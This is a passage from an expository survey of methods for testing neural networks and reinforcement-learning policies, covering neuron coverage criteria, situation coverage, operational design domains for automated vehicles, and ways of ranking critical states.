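### Finer divisions of a neuron's output

Later criteria divide each neuron's output more finely. For *k-multisection neuron coverage*, the tester runs the network on the training data and records each neuron's lowest and highest output, then splits this range into k equal sections and measures the share of sections that the tests reach. If training in the lava grid consisted only of runs from A, n₃ ranged from 1 to 4. With three sections, a test of only the first move from A reaches one section, and a test of the whole run reaches all three.

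*Neuron boundary coverage* counts outputs outside the range seen in training. B would register because it pushes n₃ down to 0 and n₄ up to 1, when n₄ was always 0 in training. *Strong neuron activation coverage* counts only outputs above the range, so it would register only n₄. Both criteria can help find situations that training left out, but they can't distinguish dangerous ones from harmless ones, because a harmless new layout can push neurons just as far out of range. *Top-k neuron coverage* counts the neurons that have at some point been among the k most active in their layer, regardless of the size of their outputs.

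Other criteria measure relations between neurons. *Sign-sign coverage* resembles a strict rule for ordinary code, under which tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome independently. For a neuron a in one layer and a neuron b in the next, the tester needs two inputs between which a and b both change sign while every other neuron in a's layer keeps its sign. This brings the criterion closer to measuring cause and effect, but it requires comparing tests in pairs. A suite of 10,000 tests has nearly 50 million pairs, and the tester has to check every neuron for each pair. Yuan and colleagues found this infeasible for modern networks, and Ren and colleagues also left it out of their experiments. The number of requirements grows even faster for criteria that cover every combination of active and inactive neurons, because a group of t neurons has 2ᵗ combinations and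 a layer contains a great many groups.

*Surprise coverage* compares a test with the training data as a whole. The tester records the outputs of a group of neurons for the training inputs and calculates how far the outputs for a new test lie from them. This distance is the test's surprise. The tester splits the range of surprise, up to a chosen maximum, into buckets, and the coverage is the share of buckets that contain a test. To score well, a suite needs inputs that range from familiar to very unusual. The tester has to choose the neurons, the distance measure, the maximum and the number of buckets. Some versions are slow because they compare every test with the whole training set. Yuan and colleagues needed more than 12 hours to assess one test suite this way for ImageNet, a large image collection, while some other criteria took a few minutes.

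### A score without thresholds

Because results depend so heavily on these choices, Yuan and colleagues designed a criterion without any. They set out eight requirements, among them that a criterion should use the exact outputs, take account of relations between neurons, be cheap to update and have no settings to tune. Their answer, *neural coverage* or NLC, measures how widely the outputs in each layer spread:

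NLC = Σ over layers of (1/m²) × Σ over i, j of |cov(nᵢ, nⱼ)|.

Here m is the number of neurons in the layer. The covariance cov(nᵢ, nⱼ) is the average over all tests of (nᵢ − mean of nᵢ) × (nⱼ − mean of nⱼ). It is far from zero when the outputs of two neurons rise and fall together, or when one rises as the other falls. The covariance of a neuron with itself is its variance, which measures how far its outputs lie from their average.

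Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, argue that NLC lacks three properties that a coverage criterion needs:

- It should be *monotonic*: adding tests never lowers the coverage, since the old tests still exercise whatever they did before.
- It should be *order-independent*: the same tests give the same result in any order.
- It should be *bounded*: there is a known maximum, so that testers can set a target and decide when to stop.

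Their example uses a single neuron. Two tests with outputs of +10 and −10 give a mean of 0 and a variance of 100. Adding two tests with outputs of +5 and −5 lowers the variance to (100 + 100 + 25 + 25)/4 = 62.5, so the larger suite scores lower even though it contains every test in the smaller one.

Yuan and colleagues were aware of this and update the score only when it rises, ignoring tests that would lower it. The score then depends on the order of the tests. If the tests with +10 and −10 come first, the score reaches 100 and the other two tests have no effect. If the tests with +5 and −5 come first, the score is 25, and the remaining tests raise it to 62.5. To find out whether this matters in practice, Kim and colleagues shuffled standard image test sets 20 times and recalculated NLC for three networks. The gap between the highest and lowest score was 0.84% to 4.22% on CIFAR-10, a collection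 of small images, and 7.46% to 10.42% on ImageNet. A developer who saw a change of that size between two versions of a test suite could not tell whether the tests had improved or had only been reordered.

Summing the covariances can also lower the score when tests cover more of the possible outputs. Suppose a layer has two neurons, and two tests give the outputs (1, 1) and (−1, −1). Both variances and the covariance are 1, so the layer's score is 4/4 = 1. Now add tests with the outputs (1, −1) and (−1, 1), so that the tests reach all four corners of the output square instead of two. The variances are still 1, but the covariance drops to 0 and the score falls to 2/4 = 0.5. Kim and colleagues suggest replacing the sum with the determinant of the table of covariances, which reflects the volume that the outputs fill. In this example the determinant rises from 0 to 1. They acknowledge that this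 change would not fix the three missing properties.

In their experiments, the last layer contributed over 89% of the total NLC, so a score meant to reflect every layer mostly reflected that one. They recommend reporting each layer's score separately.

Criteria with thresholds or sections have all three properties, because they count items from a fixed list and a covered item stays covered. Their weakness is that someone has to choose the thresholds that define the list. Kim and colleagues think a continuous measure, such as one based on volume, could be monotonic and order-independent, but it might be hard to compute and wouldn't give a simple percentage. NLC can still help compare two test suites or guide an automatic generator, provided the order effects are small enough.

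### Whether higher coverage finds more faults

A coverage criterion can have all the right mathematical properties and still be unrelated to failures. Early studies usually used *adversarial* inputs, which are ordinary inputs changed slightly to make the network err, to check whether coverage was related to failures. Coverage often rose when researchers added these inputs to a test set, and they took the increase as a sign that the criterion was sensitive to faults.

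Doubts about this grew from 2020 onwards. According to Kim and colleagues, Harel-Canada and colleagues (2020) found that increasing neuron coverage could produce less natural inputs and could even coincide with worse fault detection. Kim and colleagues also cite studies which found that higher coverage did not reliably mean a better network, and that coverage was often less effective than adversarial methods. Aghababaeyan and colleagues cite work in which coverage correlated with the number of misclassified inputs when the test set contained adversarial inputs, but not significantly when it contained only natural ones.

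Aghababaeyan and colleagues then examined natural inputs, using four image datasets and five networks. They grouped misclassified images that had similar features and similar wrong labels, and counted each group as one fault, because a hundred misread images can have the same cause. The number of faults in a test set did not correlate with coverage, but it did correlate with a measure of variety in the images, calculated without running the tested network. The fault counts rest on the assumption that similar mistakes share a cause, which is plausible but hard to verify.

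Ren and colleagues offer the clearest explanation of why coverage responds to adversarial faults if it doesn't track natural ones. They experimented on language models built on the transformer, the design behind current chatbots. They started with 5,000 texts that a model classified correctly and made two altered copies of each, one with small changes to letters or words that left the model's answer unchanged, and one with similar changes that made it wrong. For example, when the task was to decide whether two questions meant the same thing, writing "Htow" for "How" didn't change the answer, but writing "medicwne" for "medicine" did. The researchers added each set of copies to the originals and compared the increase in coverage.

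The two increases were almost the same. In GPT-type models, the harmless copies raised neuron boundary coverage by 21.6 percentage points and the harmful ones by 22.1. Averaged over all criteria and model types, the harmful copies added 0.28 percentage points more according to the results, or 0.32 according to the summary of findings. Repeated runs suggest that the difference is real for most criteria, though not for NLC, but it is far too small to be useful. Coverage rises mainly because the texts are new to the model, so a tester who sees a 20-point rise learns very little about whether the new tests contain errors.

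In the same experiments, plain NLC fell in every case when the researchers added erroneous texts to the originals. This is the lack of monotonicity that Kim and colleagues describe, and it makes a test suite look worse after gaining thousands of failing tests.

Ren and colleagues studied only errors that an attack had produced, so their result does not replace the one on natural faults. Their largest model had 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Measuring coverage requires access to every neuron's output, so outsiders can't measure it for a commercial model they can only send requests to.

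Kim and colleagues would prefer to judge criteria against developers' real mistakes or deliberately planted ones. As a small step towards this, they tested 101 networks into which a tool had inserted typical development errors. An ordinary test set exposed 44 of the faulty networks, and a version of it with adversarial changes too weak to alter the original network's answers exposed 46. The difference is small, but Yuan and colleagues had assumed that the altered tests were clearly inferior and had rated criteria lower for giving them high scores.

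All of these studies judge a network on separate inputs. The driving networks in *DeepXplore*, for instance, receive a single camera image and return a steering angle, and no car moves as a result. Whether a policy's decision is good can depend on what follows, as with the whisky in the earlier grid. But neuron coverage pools the activations from every step, so for a network without memory it stays the same if the steps are reordered. This is desirable when comparing test suites, but it means coverage contains no information about how one decision led to the next.

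### Coverage as a measure of variety

There is better evidence that coverage reflects how varied a test set is. Pei and colleagues compared the neurons that pairs of handwritten digit images activated in LeNet-5, where each image activated about 84 of the 268 neurons. Two images of the same digit shared 74.2 active neurons on average, while images of different digits shared 45.9. A test suite with several digits therefore covers more neurons than one of the same size with a single digit.

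Yuan and colleagues tested this systematically by building test sets that they believed they could rank by variety. For a network that judged film reviews, they compared the real test reviews with two sets made by shuffling the words of only 100 reviews. One was as large as the real set and the other was ten times larger. On most of the older criteria, at most settings, the larger shuffled set scored higher than the real reviews. The NLC scores were in the expected order, with 1,279.81 for the real reviews, 132.99 for the larger shuffled set and 11.01 for the smaller one.

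Ren and colleagues applied the same idea to transformers. On classification tasks, they found the expected order in 26 of 33 combinations of model, criterion and setting. Many of the exceptions came from NLC and from neuron coverage with a low threshold, which was already close to 100%. On translation and summarisation, they found the expected order in 18 of 22 combinations.

Kim and colleagues dispute the ranking these experiments rely on. Noisy copies of one image may look alike to a person but affect the network in different ways. The researchers made sets of noisy copies from 100 images and compared the resulting activation patterns with those of the full test set. The patterns were close to those of the full set when the 100 images were chosen at random, but differed far more when all 100 came from one cluster of similar images. By this measure, a set made from few originals isn't always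 much less varied than the full set, so a criterion that doesn't give it a lower score may not be wrong.

Ren and colleagues also ran a test that is less open to this objection. They compared 2,500 texts from one category, 5,000 texts from the same category, and 5,000 texts split evenly between two categories. Coverage rose in this order in 30 of 33 combinations. Part of this result is automatic, because a monotonic criterion can't fall when texts are added to a set. The comparison between the two sets of 5,000 is more informative, and the mixed set nearly always had higher coverage. But a tester who knows the categories can count them without looking inside the network.

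Aghababaeyan and colleagues, in contrast, found no correlation between coverage and variety in natural test sets. The results may be compatible, because leaving out a whole category or making thousands of copies of a few texts creates large differences, while samples from the same collection of natural images differ much less. Coverage seems useful for detecting a very narrow suite, but it is a poor basis for choosing between two reasonable ones.

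### Coverage as a guide for generating tests

Coverage can also steer a program that creates new tests. *DeepXplore* does this with several networks trained for the same task:

1. It takes an input on which all the networks agree, such as a photo that they all label as a car.
2. It picks one network, and also a neuron that no test has activated yet.
3. It changes the input in small steps that make the chosen network less confident in the label, keep the others confident, and increase the output of the unused neuron. Limits on the changes, such as only brightening or darkening the whole image, keep the input realistic.
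4. When the networks disagree, it saves the input as a test, since at least one of them is probably wrong.

The disagreement serves as the oracle, so nobody has to label the new inputs. Pei and colleagues tested what coverage contributes by running the procedure on digits three times with the neuron term and three times without it. The term raised neuron coverage by only 1.1 to 1.3 percentage points, moved the images 7% to 30% further from their originals, and reduced the number of disagreements by 10% to 14%. Pei and colleagues consider this worthwhile because many similar disagreements may have one cause. However, they measured variety as the distance between each new image and its original. Images can all move a long way in the same direction, so a greater distance does not show that the program found more kinds of error.

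Ren and colleagues obtained a clearer gain with a simpler method. Their program altered texts at random, for example by replacing words with synonyms or changing the tense. It saved each text that fooled the model. If a text only raised coverage, the program kept it for further changes. Each strategy produced 10,000 texts.

| Guidance | Texts that fooled the model |
|---|---|
| none | 1,589 |
| neuron coverage | 1,604 |
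| neuron boundary coverage | 1,815 |
| strong neuron activation coverage | 1,801 |
| all three | 2,045 |

The combination raised the success rate from 15.89% to 20.45%, a gain of 4.56 percentage points, or nearly 29% more errors for the same number of texts. The abstract also gives this figure, but the introduction gives a gain of 3.35%, which does not match the results. Neuron coverage alone, the original measure, contributed 0.15 points.

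This is the strongest evidence in favour of coverage, because it concerns errors found, not just a score. But part of the gain might come from longer running time or from changing the same text several times. Calculating all three criteria took about 265 seconds on the classification task, and Ren and colleagues give no running time for the unguided program, which might have found more errors if it had run for as long. The guided program also returns to texts that raised coverage and changes them again. A fairer comparison would include a program that picks texts for further changes at random, to separate the effect of coverage from that of repeated changes.

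## Coverage measured over situations

A tester can also ignore the neurons and record which situations the policy meets during its tests. This requires no access to the weights, and people can understand the gaps in the record, such as "no test at night in the rain". But there can be too many situations to test. If ten variables describe a state and each has ten possible values, there are 10¹⁰ states. At a thousand tests per second, testing each state once would take almost four months.

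*Combinatorial interaction testing* makes this manageable by covering combinations of only a few variables at a time. *Pairwise coverage* requires every pair of values from any two variables to occur together in at least one test. Ten variables with ten values each form 45 pairs, and each pair has 10 × 10 = 100 combinations of values, for a total of 4,500. Each test contains one combination from each pair, or 45 in all, so at least 100 tests are necessary. In general, for groups of t variables out of k, each with v values, there are C(k, t) × vᵗ combinations, where C(k, t) is the number of ways to choose the group. A suite needs at least vᵗ tests to cover them.

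| Variables per group | Combinations to cover | Minimum number of tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10 |
| 2 | 4,500 | 100 |
| 3 | 120,000 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 10¹⁰ | 10¹⁰ |

Pairwise coverage can miss any failure that needs three particular values at once, such as darkness, a wet road and a pedestrian in black clothes. If each variable has ten values, any three variables have 1,000 combinations, and a suite of 100 tests covers at most a tenth of them. Pairwise coverage also leaves out the order of events, because each pair describes a single moment.

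### Grids over chosen variables

Most real variables, such as speed or distance, are continuous. A tester can split each variable's range into intervals at chosen cut points and treat every combination of intervals as a cell. The tester then uses the states recorded during the tests to calculate the share of cells visited and list the empty ones.

The small network in the previous section received two numbers: r, the number of columns left to the goal (0 to 4), and l, whether there is lava to the right (1 if so, 0 if not). These have ten combinations, and the run from A covers the five with l = 0. Four of the others are impossible, because the cell to the right is lava only in the second column, where r is 3. The remaining combination occurs at cell B, so after a single test, the tester can use the list of gaps to find one of the most important decisions in the grid. But this works only because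 someone chose l as a variable. With r alone, the run from A would give 100% coverage, and B would seem to need no test.

The number of cells in a grid also grows quickly as variables are added. Cart-pole, a standard exercise in which an agent balances a pole on a moving cart, has four variables, so dividing each into ten intervals gives 10,000 cells. A motorway simulator that outputs two coordinates and two speeds for each of five cars has twenty variables, and the same division gives 10²⁰ cells.

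### A flat map of the states

*Assessing and Accelerating Coverage in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kusari, 2020) avoids this growth by reducing the states to two dimensions. After each batch of episodes, the t-SNE technique places the states that the agent visited during training on a map, with similar states close together. Kusari then lays a grid over the map and calculates the share of cells that contain a state.

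The experiment compared ordinary training with training from deliberately chosen starting states, either in unexplored areas or close to the start that had scored best so far. Across 50 cart-pole runs, the deliberate starts raised coverage by 19.5% and reward per episode by 42.3% after 1,000 episodes. Both also rose in a single run on a motorway simulator.

Kusari did not count failures, so the experiment doesn't show whether gaps in the map help to find failures. The higher reward may also come partly from easier starts, since with the published settings about 86% of episodes began near a high-scoring start by the end of training. The coverage percentage is relative to a grid that extends only as far as the states already visited, not to the whole state space. t-SNE also produces a new map for each batch, so the same state can land in different cells. Kusari calls the measure "pseudo-coverage"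 and claims only that more is better.

### Features learned from data

When the policy sees camera images, nobody has a ready list of variables to divide. Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2023), in *Input Distribution Coverage*, obtain one from a *variational autoencoder*. This is a pair of networks trained on the same images as the network under test. One compresses an image into a short list of numbers, called latent features, and the other rebuilds the image from them. For simple drawings, these features can correspond to position, size or shape, but the method works without anyone knowing what they mean. It has four steps:

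1. A filter removes test images that look too unlike the training data.
2. The first network converts each remaining image into latent features, and the tester drops features that hardly vary.
3. The tester cuts each feature's range into intervals that should occur equally often.
4. A program counts the combinations of t intervals that appear in the tests and divides by the number that are plausible.

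Dola and colleagues give a small example with four drawings, five features and four intervals per feature. The filter removes one drawing, which is entirely black. With t = 1, the other three cover 11 of the 20 intervals, or 55%. Because the second network turns features back into images, they could produce two new drawings that covered the remaining nine intervals.

An earlier proposal, *Manifold for Machine Learning Assurance* (2020), required a test for every combination of all the features. For the largest autoencoder that Dola and colleagues used, which has 63 features divided into 20 intervals each, that is about 10⁸¹ combinations. Testing combinations of only three features at a time reduces the number to about 318 million. One image covers nearly 40,000 of these, so a suite of 10,000 images can cover a substantial share.

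To check whether the measure responds to variety, Dola and colleagues used drawings of white shapes whose true features they knew. One suite with two sizes of shape had a median coverage of 60.64%. Adding about 12,000 drawings of a third size raised it to 70.93%, while adding about 221,000 more drawings of the first two sizes raised it only to 63.16%. In 585 of 750 such comparisons, adding drawings with new feature values raised coverage more than adding a much larger number with familiar values. Rotation was the exception, probably because a square turned by 90 degrees looks the same, so situations that differ in a tester's description can give the network identical input.

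The evidence that this coverage finds faults is much weaker. Dola and colleagues report correlations of 0.99 to 1 between coverage and the number of images a network got wrong. But each suite in the sequence contained the previous one plus more images, so neither coverage nor the error count could fall. Almost any measure that grows with the suite would have produced a similar correlation. In *Generating Diverse and Rare Inputs for Neural Networks*, Dola, McDaniel and colleagues (2024) later used latent combinations to generate tests, and report that these tests reached rare failures more effectively than existing methods.

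The filter is useful because invalid images can raise neuron coverage and make a suite look better than it is, as *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models* (2021) points out. However, *TEASMA* (2023) notes that the latent features are only usable for inputs that resemble the autoencoder's training data. A filter trained on ordinary roads might well reject the wall with a photograph of a road on it, which none of the strongest driving models in *Fail2Drive* stopped for. Filters also differ in what they accept as realistic. Of 2,000 generated images, the three filters that Dola and colleagues compared accepted 1,628, 1,686 and 1,845.

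Like the studies of neuron coverage, these experiments used separate images, so they contain nothing about how one situation leads to another.

### Models learned from recorded episodes

*Learning Environment Models with Continuous Stochastic Dynamics* (2023) builds a simplified model of an environment from recorded episodes. The method reduces the number of dimensions, groups similar states into labeled clusters and learns how likely each action is to lead from one cluster to another. To improve the model, it uses the current version to calculate the policy most likely to solve the task, runs that policy in the real environment and learns again from the new episodes. In some cases these policies earned more reward than agents trained by deep reinforcement learning, which suggests that the simplified models kept much of what mattered for the task.

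With such a model, a tester can plan a route to a chosen cluster or list the transitions that no test has used. *Bridging the Gap Between Models in RL* (Tappler and Lorber, 2024) compared several ways of choosing tests from a learned Markov decision process for an agent that plays *Super Mario Bros*. Intelligent selection found more failures, but the tests that found them did not necessarily have high neuron coverage. The increase in failures found is the most direct evidence that dividing up situations can help test a policy, although it comes from a single game.

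A model learned from episodes leaves out states that no recorded run has reached. This removes many impossible situations, but also possible ones that are rare. Whoever collects the episodes therefore strongly influences which gaps the tester can see.

### The operational design domain

Before testing an automated vehicle, the manufacturer can limit the situations to be covered by declaring an *operational design domain*, the conditions in which the system may run, such as types of road, speeds, weather and times of day. Suppose a shuttle may use two kinds of road, in dry weather or light rain, by day, at dusk or at night, in light or heavy traffic. These conditions have 2 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 24 combinations, so testers can try each one many times. Allowing heavy rain as well would raise the number to 36. If heavy rain is excluded, though, the shuttle has to notice when light rain becomes heavy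 and stop safely, which also needs testing.

Besides these conditions, a scenario needs events, such as a pedestrian stepping into the road, and details, such as the pedestrian's speed and distance from the shuttle. Two test suites can therefore both cover all 24 combinations of conditions even if one has much more demanding events than the other.

Regulators have adopted the concept. The European Commission's vehicle rules define automated valet parking as a feature that works within an operational design domain. In June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. There are two versions, UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26, because the forum's members belong to two treaties. According to a summary of the proposal for the second version on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation (*ADS*, 2026), manufacturers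 must run a safety management system, test in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and monitor the vehicles after release. They must also write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough. According to WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026), the system must drive at least as well as a competent human, and simulators must meet strict criteria for credibility.

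The law firm Sidley noted in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) that the draft relied on this argument instead of a single performance threshold. A manufacturer therefore has to justify its choice of scenarios and can't just cite a coverage percentage. GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29 Regulatory Project* lists a January 2026 working paper on an annex that uses the operational design domain to identify driving skills and scenarios. An April proposal, GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), deals with dependencies between conditions, which affect how many combinations need testing. For example, no scenario has to combine snow on the road with a temperature of 30 °C.

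Reports differ on when the rules take effect. An official quoted in The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* expected them to take effect in January 2027, while WAM reported a date about one month after adoption. Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) reports that China is preparing mandatory national standards with more detailed requirements.

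### States that the policy never reaches

Impossible combinations make coverage percentages hard to interpret. In the lava grid, a suite can cover at most six of the ten combinations of r and l, so a perfect suite scores 60%. A tester can see which four to remove there, but in a complex simulator an empty cell may be impossible or merely rare, and more test runs may not settle which. Ordinary software has a similar problem. Dola and colleagues point out that some coverage criteria count program paths that can never run. Their own method excludes implausible combinations, but it judges plausibility by the training images. A picture of a car stopped across three lanes can look realistic even if the policy would never drive the car into that position.

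The states a learned policy can reach also change when the policy changes. The flawed policy from the first lava example visits nine of the 25 cells from its three starting positions, so coverage stays at 36% however many episodes the tester runs. It never visits D, so a tester might drop the test there as irrelevant. Suppose retraining then removes the detour at A, and the agent walks straight along its row but still steps up when it stands on D. Nine episodes in ten now end in the lava, and the tester could have predicted this failure from the discarded test.

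Coverage can rise while the policy becomes much worse. The earlier retrained version, which goes from A through B into the lava, visits one more cell than the original policy, which raises coverage to 40%.

Coverage requirements therefore make more sense for some variables than for others. Weather, road layout and starting positions don't depend on the policy, so a tester can insist on covering their possible combinations. The agent's own speed and position depend heavily on the policy, so low coverage of them may only mean that the agent drives sensibly. Tests that place the agent directly in a state like D are worth keeping for later versions, as long as nobody counts failures in those tests as failures in current use.

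### Whether one test can stand for a cell

Coverage saves work only if the policy behaves similarly throughout each cell, and the moved bridge in *AI Safety Gridworlds* showed that a network may not. *Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2019) treats testing as statistical sampling, which lets testers calculate how much dividing situations into cells helps.

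Suppose a tester divides the situations into twenty equally common cells and the policy fails in 5% of all situations. A suite with one random test per cell has 100% coverage, but its chance of finding a failure depends on how the failures are distributed. If they fill one cell completely, the suite is certain to find one, while twenty tests drawn at random from all situations have a chance of only 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If the policy instead fails in 5% of the situations in every cell, the suite also has a 64% chance, so dividing the situations into cells does not improve the chance of finding a failure.

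Li and colleagues describe the same difference with a standard formula from statistics. Let H be 1 if the policy fails in a random situation and 0 otherwise. Then

variance of H = average variance within cells + variance of the failure rate between cells.

Sampling evenly over equally common cells removes the variance between cells from the error of the estimated failure rate, but the variance within cells remains. In the example, the two add up to 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475. Sampling this way removes all of that variance when the failures fill one cell, and none of it when they are spread evenly over the cells.

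Smaller cells are more likely to be uniform, but they need more tests, and a tester can't know in advance which details matter. At roadworks, for example, the *PlanT 2.0* planner reacted only to the cones, so the seemingly sensible cell "roadworks in the car's lane" contains both complete success and complete failure. Running several varied tests in each cell partly solves this problem. If the results differ, the cell is too coarse, and the tester can look for the detail that separates the passes from the failures.

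A division can still be useful when its cells are not uniform. Li and colleagues chose test images so that the network's last internal layer responded to them much as it did to the full collection. They needed about half as many labelled images as random sampling to estimate accuracy with the same precision. A simpler division, based on the network's confidence in its answers, worked very well when the network suited the new data. The benefit dropped sharply when the network did not suit the data, because its confidence values became unreliable.

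## Ranking states by how much the decision matters

A tester who covers every cell evenly runs as many tests on an empty stretch of road as on a busy junction. By ranking states by importance, the tester can concentrate on those where a wrong action does the most harm. But importance depends on Q∗, which nobody knows for a realistic task, and methods for ranking states differ mainly in what they use instead.

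### Scores from the policy's own values

Many training algorithms estimate the policy's own action values, so the method that takes the least computation uses those estimates. Amir and Amir did this in 2018 with HIGHLIGHTS, a program that makes short video summaries of an agent's behavior. According to *From Actions to Words* (2025), it scores a state by the gap between the highest and lowest action values, as in the lava grid, but with the policy's own values in place of Q∗. HIGHLIGHTS keeps the highest-scoring states from simulated episodes, each with a few steps before and after. To avoid repeating similar moments, a later version compares each new state with the most similar one in the summary and keeps whichever scores higher. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) traces this notion of importance to work by Clouse in 1996. *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement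 Learning* (2019) describes a study in which people watched summaries of three Pac-Man agents with different amounts of training. They judged the agents' relative skill better from HIGHLIGHTS summaries than from other kinds.

*Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States* (Huang, Bhatia and colleagues, 2018) subtracts the average action value, instead of the lowest, from the highest, and calls a state critical if the result exceeds a threshold. The two scores differ when only some actions are bad. At cell B in the lava grid, one of the four moves leads into the lava. With perfect play afterwards, best minus worst is about 10, and best minus average is about 2.5. If three of the four moves led into the lava, best minus worst would still be about 10, but best minus average would be about 7.5. Both scores therefore reflect how bad a mistake could be, but only best minus average reflects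 how many of the actions are mistakes.

For policies without action values, Huang and colleagues also count a state as critical if the policy's *entropy* there is low. Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its probabilities over the actions. This score makes sense for their policies because their training algorithm rewards random behaviour wherever it does little harm to performance. Even so, they found action values more reliable, because a policy can exploit quirks of the environment to raise its entropy.

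These scores have a serious flaw for testing because a state's importance score is wrong if the policy's values there are wrong. Suppose the network that walks right at B has learned a value of 0.998 for that move, as if the lava were ordinary floor. Moving down also has a value of 0.998, and the other two moves have 0.997. The importance score at B is then 0.001, the same as at A, and a tester who works down the list will reach B very late.

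Exact values would not fully solve this, because the policy's own values are calculated as if the same policy keeps playing afterwards. If the policy would also end up in the lava from every cell next to B, all four moves at B have nearly the same value, so B looks unimportant.

Huang and colleagues wanted to show people a policy's critical states before they decide whether to use it. They give the example of a car that doesn't recognise stopping at a red light as critical. The missing red light would be a useful warning, but only if someone noticed it was missing. In a study with 72 people, the researchers assembled sets of critical states for *Pong*, some with deliberate errors. When a set showed the policy taking a wrong action, people trusted the policy much less. When a set left out an important kind of state, their ratings did not fall, and there was only weak evidence that they took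 control more often.

### Disturbing the policy and measuring the damage

A tester can also measure a state's importance by changing the policy's actions and observing the result. *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines the *true criticality* of a state as the average drop in reward when n random actions in a row replace the policy's own. An earlier paper on the method, *Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* (2023), estimates true criticality by repeating the run until the average drop is 95% likely to be within 0.2 of the true value.

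Repeating this for every state is slow, so the method uses a score that is faster to compute and tends to rise and fall with true criticality. It converts this score into a *safety margin*, the number of random actions the agent can take before the chance of losing more than a chosen amount reaches 5%. In the Atari game *Beamrider*, the 5% of decisions with the lowest margins contained 47% of the agent's losses.

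However, the measure can fail where a policy is already wrong. At B, the flawed policy walks into the lava, so a random move is more likely to help than to harm. If the policy acts well from the neighbouring cells, replacing its move at B with a random one raises the average reward by about 7.5. The true criticality of B is then about −7.5, so the worst decision in the grid ranks last.

Random actions are also a poor model of the mistakes a robot arm makes, which are usually small. In *Where Small Mistakes Matter*, Ciftci, Kang and colleagues (2026) score a state by the worst effect a small error could have. They train an adversary to make the task fail by slightly disturbing the actions of a policy trained to imitate demonstrations. The score is the increase in predicted failure when the adversary disturbs the demonstrated action.

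When a robot picks up a hammer, this score peaks just before the grasp, while the gripper is lining up with the handle. Huang and colleagues' best-minus-average score misses this moment. Ciftci and colleagues say this is because that score averages over all possible actions, most of which don't resemble small errors, and needs accurate values for all of them.

Ciftci and colleagues compared the scores by training new policies with more weight on high-scoring states. Across four simulated tasks, the average success rate was 61.5% with their new score, 48.5% with equal weights and 46.0% with the best-minus-average score. There were 100 runs per task, so the difference between the last two could easily be due to chance. The experiment shows that the new score is useful for training, but they did not use it to choose tests.

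In *CARL*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured the importance of states for a language model that answers questions by searching the web. In each of 294 states from 70 tasks, they had the model choose its action several times, completed each run without further randomness, and calculated the standard deviation of the final rewards. The choice had almost no effect on the result in more than half of the states, while about 10% had a standard deviation above 0.4.

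If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the share of choices that lead to a right answer. A score above 0.4 then means p is between 20% and 80%. But a state where the model always makes the same wrong choice scores 0, so this measure also misses confident mistakes.

Because resampling takes a lot of compute, Shen and colleagues use high entropy as a sign of importance, whereas Huang and colleagues use low entropy. Each rule can work for the policies it was designed for. Huang and colleagues trained policies to act randomly where little was at stake, while Shen and colleagues' measure can only be high if the model varies its choice. A tester therefore can't interpret entropy without knowing how the policy was trained. For agents that use tools, *Critical-State RL* (2026) also counts a state as critical only if the environment or another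 oracle can label what happened there within a few turns.

### Borrowing fault localisation from ordinary software

Pouget, Chockler and colleagues (2020), in *Ranking Policy Decisions*, adapted a debugging technique called *fault localisation*. In ordinary software, it compares the lines that each test runs: those that appear often in failing tests and rarely in passing ones are the most likely to contain the fault. Pouget and colleagues apply this to a policy's decisions:

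1. The tester chooses a default action, such as repeating the previous action, and a condition for success, such as a minimum score.
2. A program runs the policy many times. Whenever the policy reaches a new state, the program replaces its action with the default at a fixed probability. If the state comes up again in the same run, the program sticks to its earlier choice.
3. The program marks each run as a pass or a fail.
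4. It ranks the states by how strongly replacing the decision is associated with failure.

The researchers combined four formulas for the last step. One of them, the Ochiai score, is

score(s) = F_r / √((F_r + F_k) × (F_r + P_r)).

Here F_r is the number of failing runs that replaced the decision in s, F_k is the number of failing runs that kept it, and P_r is the number of passing runs that replaced it. (The paper's own definitions swap kept and replaced decisions. Taken literally, they would put the policy's most harmful decisions first, which contradicts the paper's aim.)

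Suppose 100 runs visit a state, 40 of them fail, and the program replaces the decision in 40 of the 100. If 30 of the replacements are in failing runs and 10 are in passing runs, the score is 30/√(40 × 40) = 0.75. If replacing the decision made no difference, we would expect 16 replacements in failing runs and 24 in passing runs, and the score would be 16/√(40 × 40) = 0.4.

This method needs neither the network's weights nor a model of the environment. It can also rank states the policy would not normally visit, because the default actions lead the policy off its usual path.

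Pouget and colleagues checked the rankings by building *pruned policies*, which follow the original policy in the top-ranked states and take the default action everywhere else. The table shows how many of the original policy's decisions a pruned policy had to keep to recover 90% of the original reward.

| Environment | States kept, ranked | States kept, random order | Steps using the original policy, ranked |
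|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 31% | 65% | 22% |
| MiniGrid | 49% | 99% | 76% |
| *Pong* | 21% | 79% | 42% |
| *Breakout* | 10% | 100% | 54% |
| *Space Invaders* | 30% | 100% | 93% |

The cart-pole result is strong, since the default action was good enough in nearly four fifths of the steps. In *Space Invaders*, the original policy still chose 93% of the actions, so most of the removed states were rarely visited. The results also use the best of the four formulas at each point, an advantage the random order didn't have.

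In 6 of the 23 Atari games, the pruned policies never recovered 90% of the reward. The runs had visited too few of the possible states, so many states had no score. In *Breakout*, grouping states by only the positions of the ball and paddle reduced the share of steps that needed the original policy from 54% to 41%.

Pruning shows which decisions contribute to the policy's success, but a tester wants to find the wrong ones. Pouget and colleagues compared a good and a bad cart-pole policy in the 10% of states ranked highest for the good policy. The two policies chose the same action in 80% of those states, and most of the differences were in lower-ranked states. The researchers suggest that training gets the most important decisions right first. If so, a tester who checks only the top of the list may find few faults.

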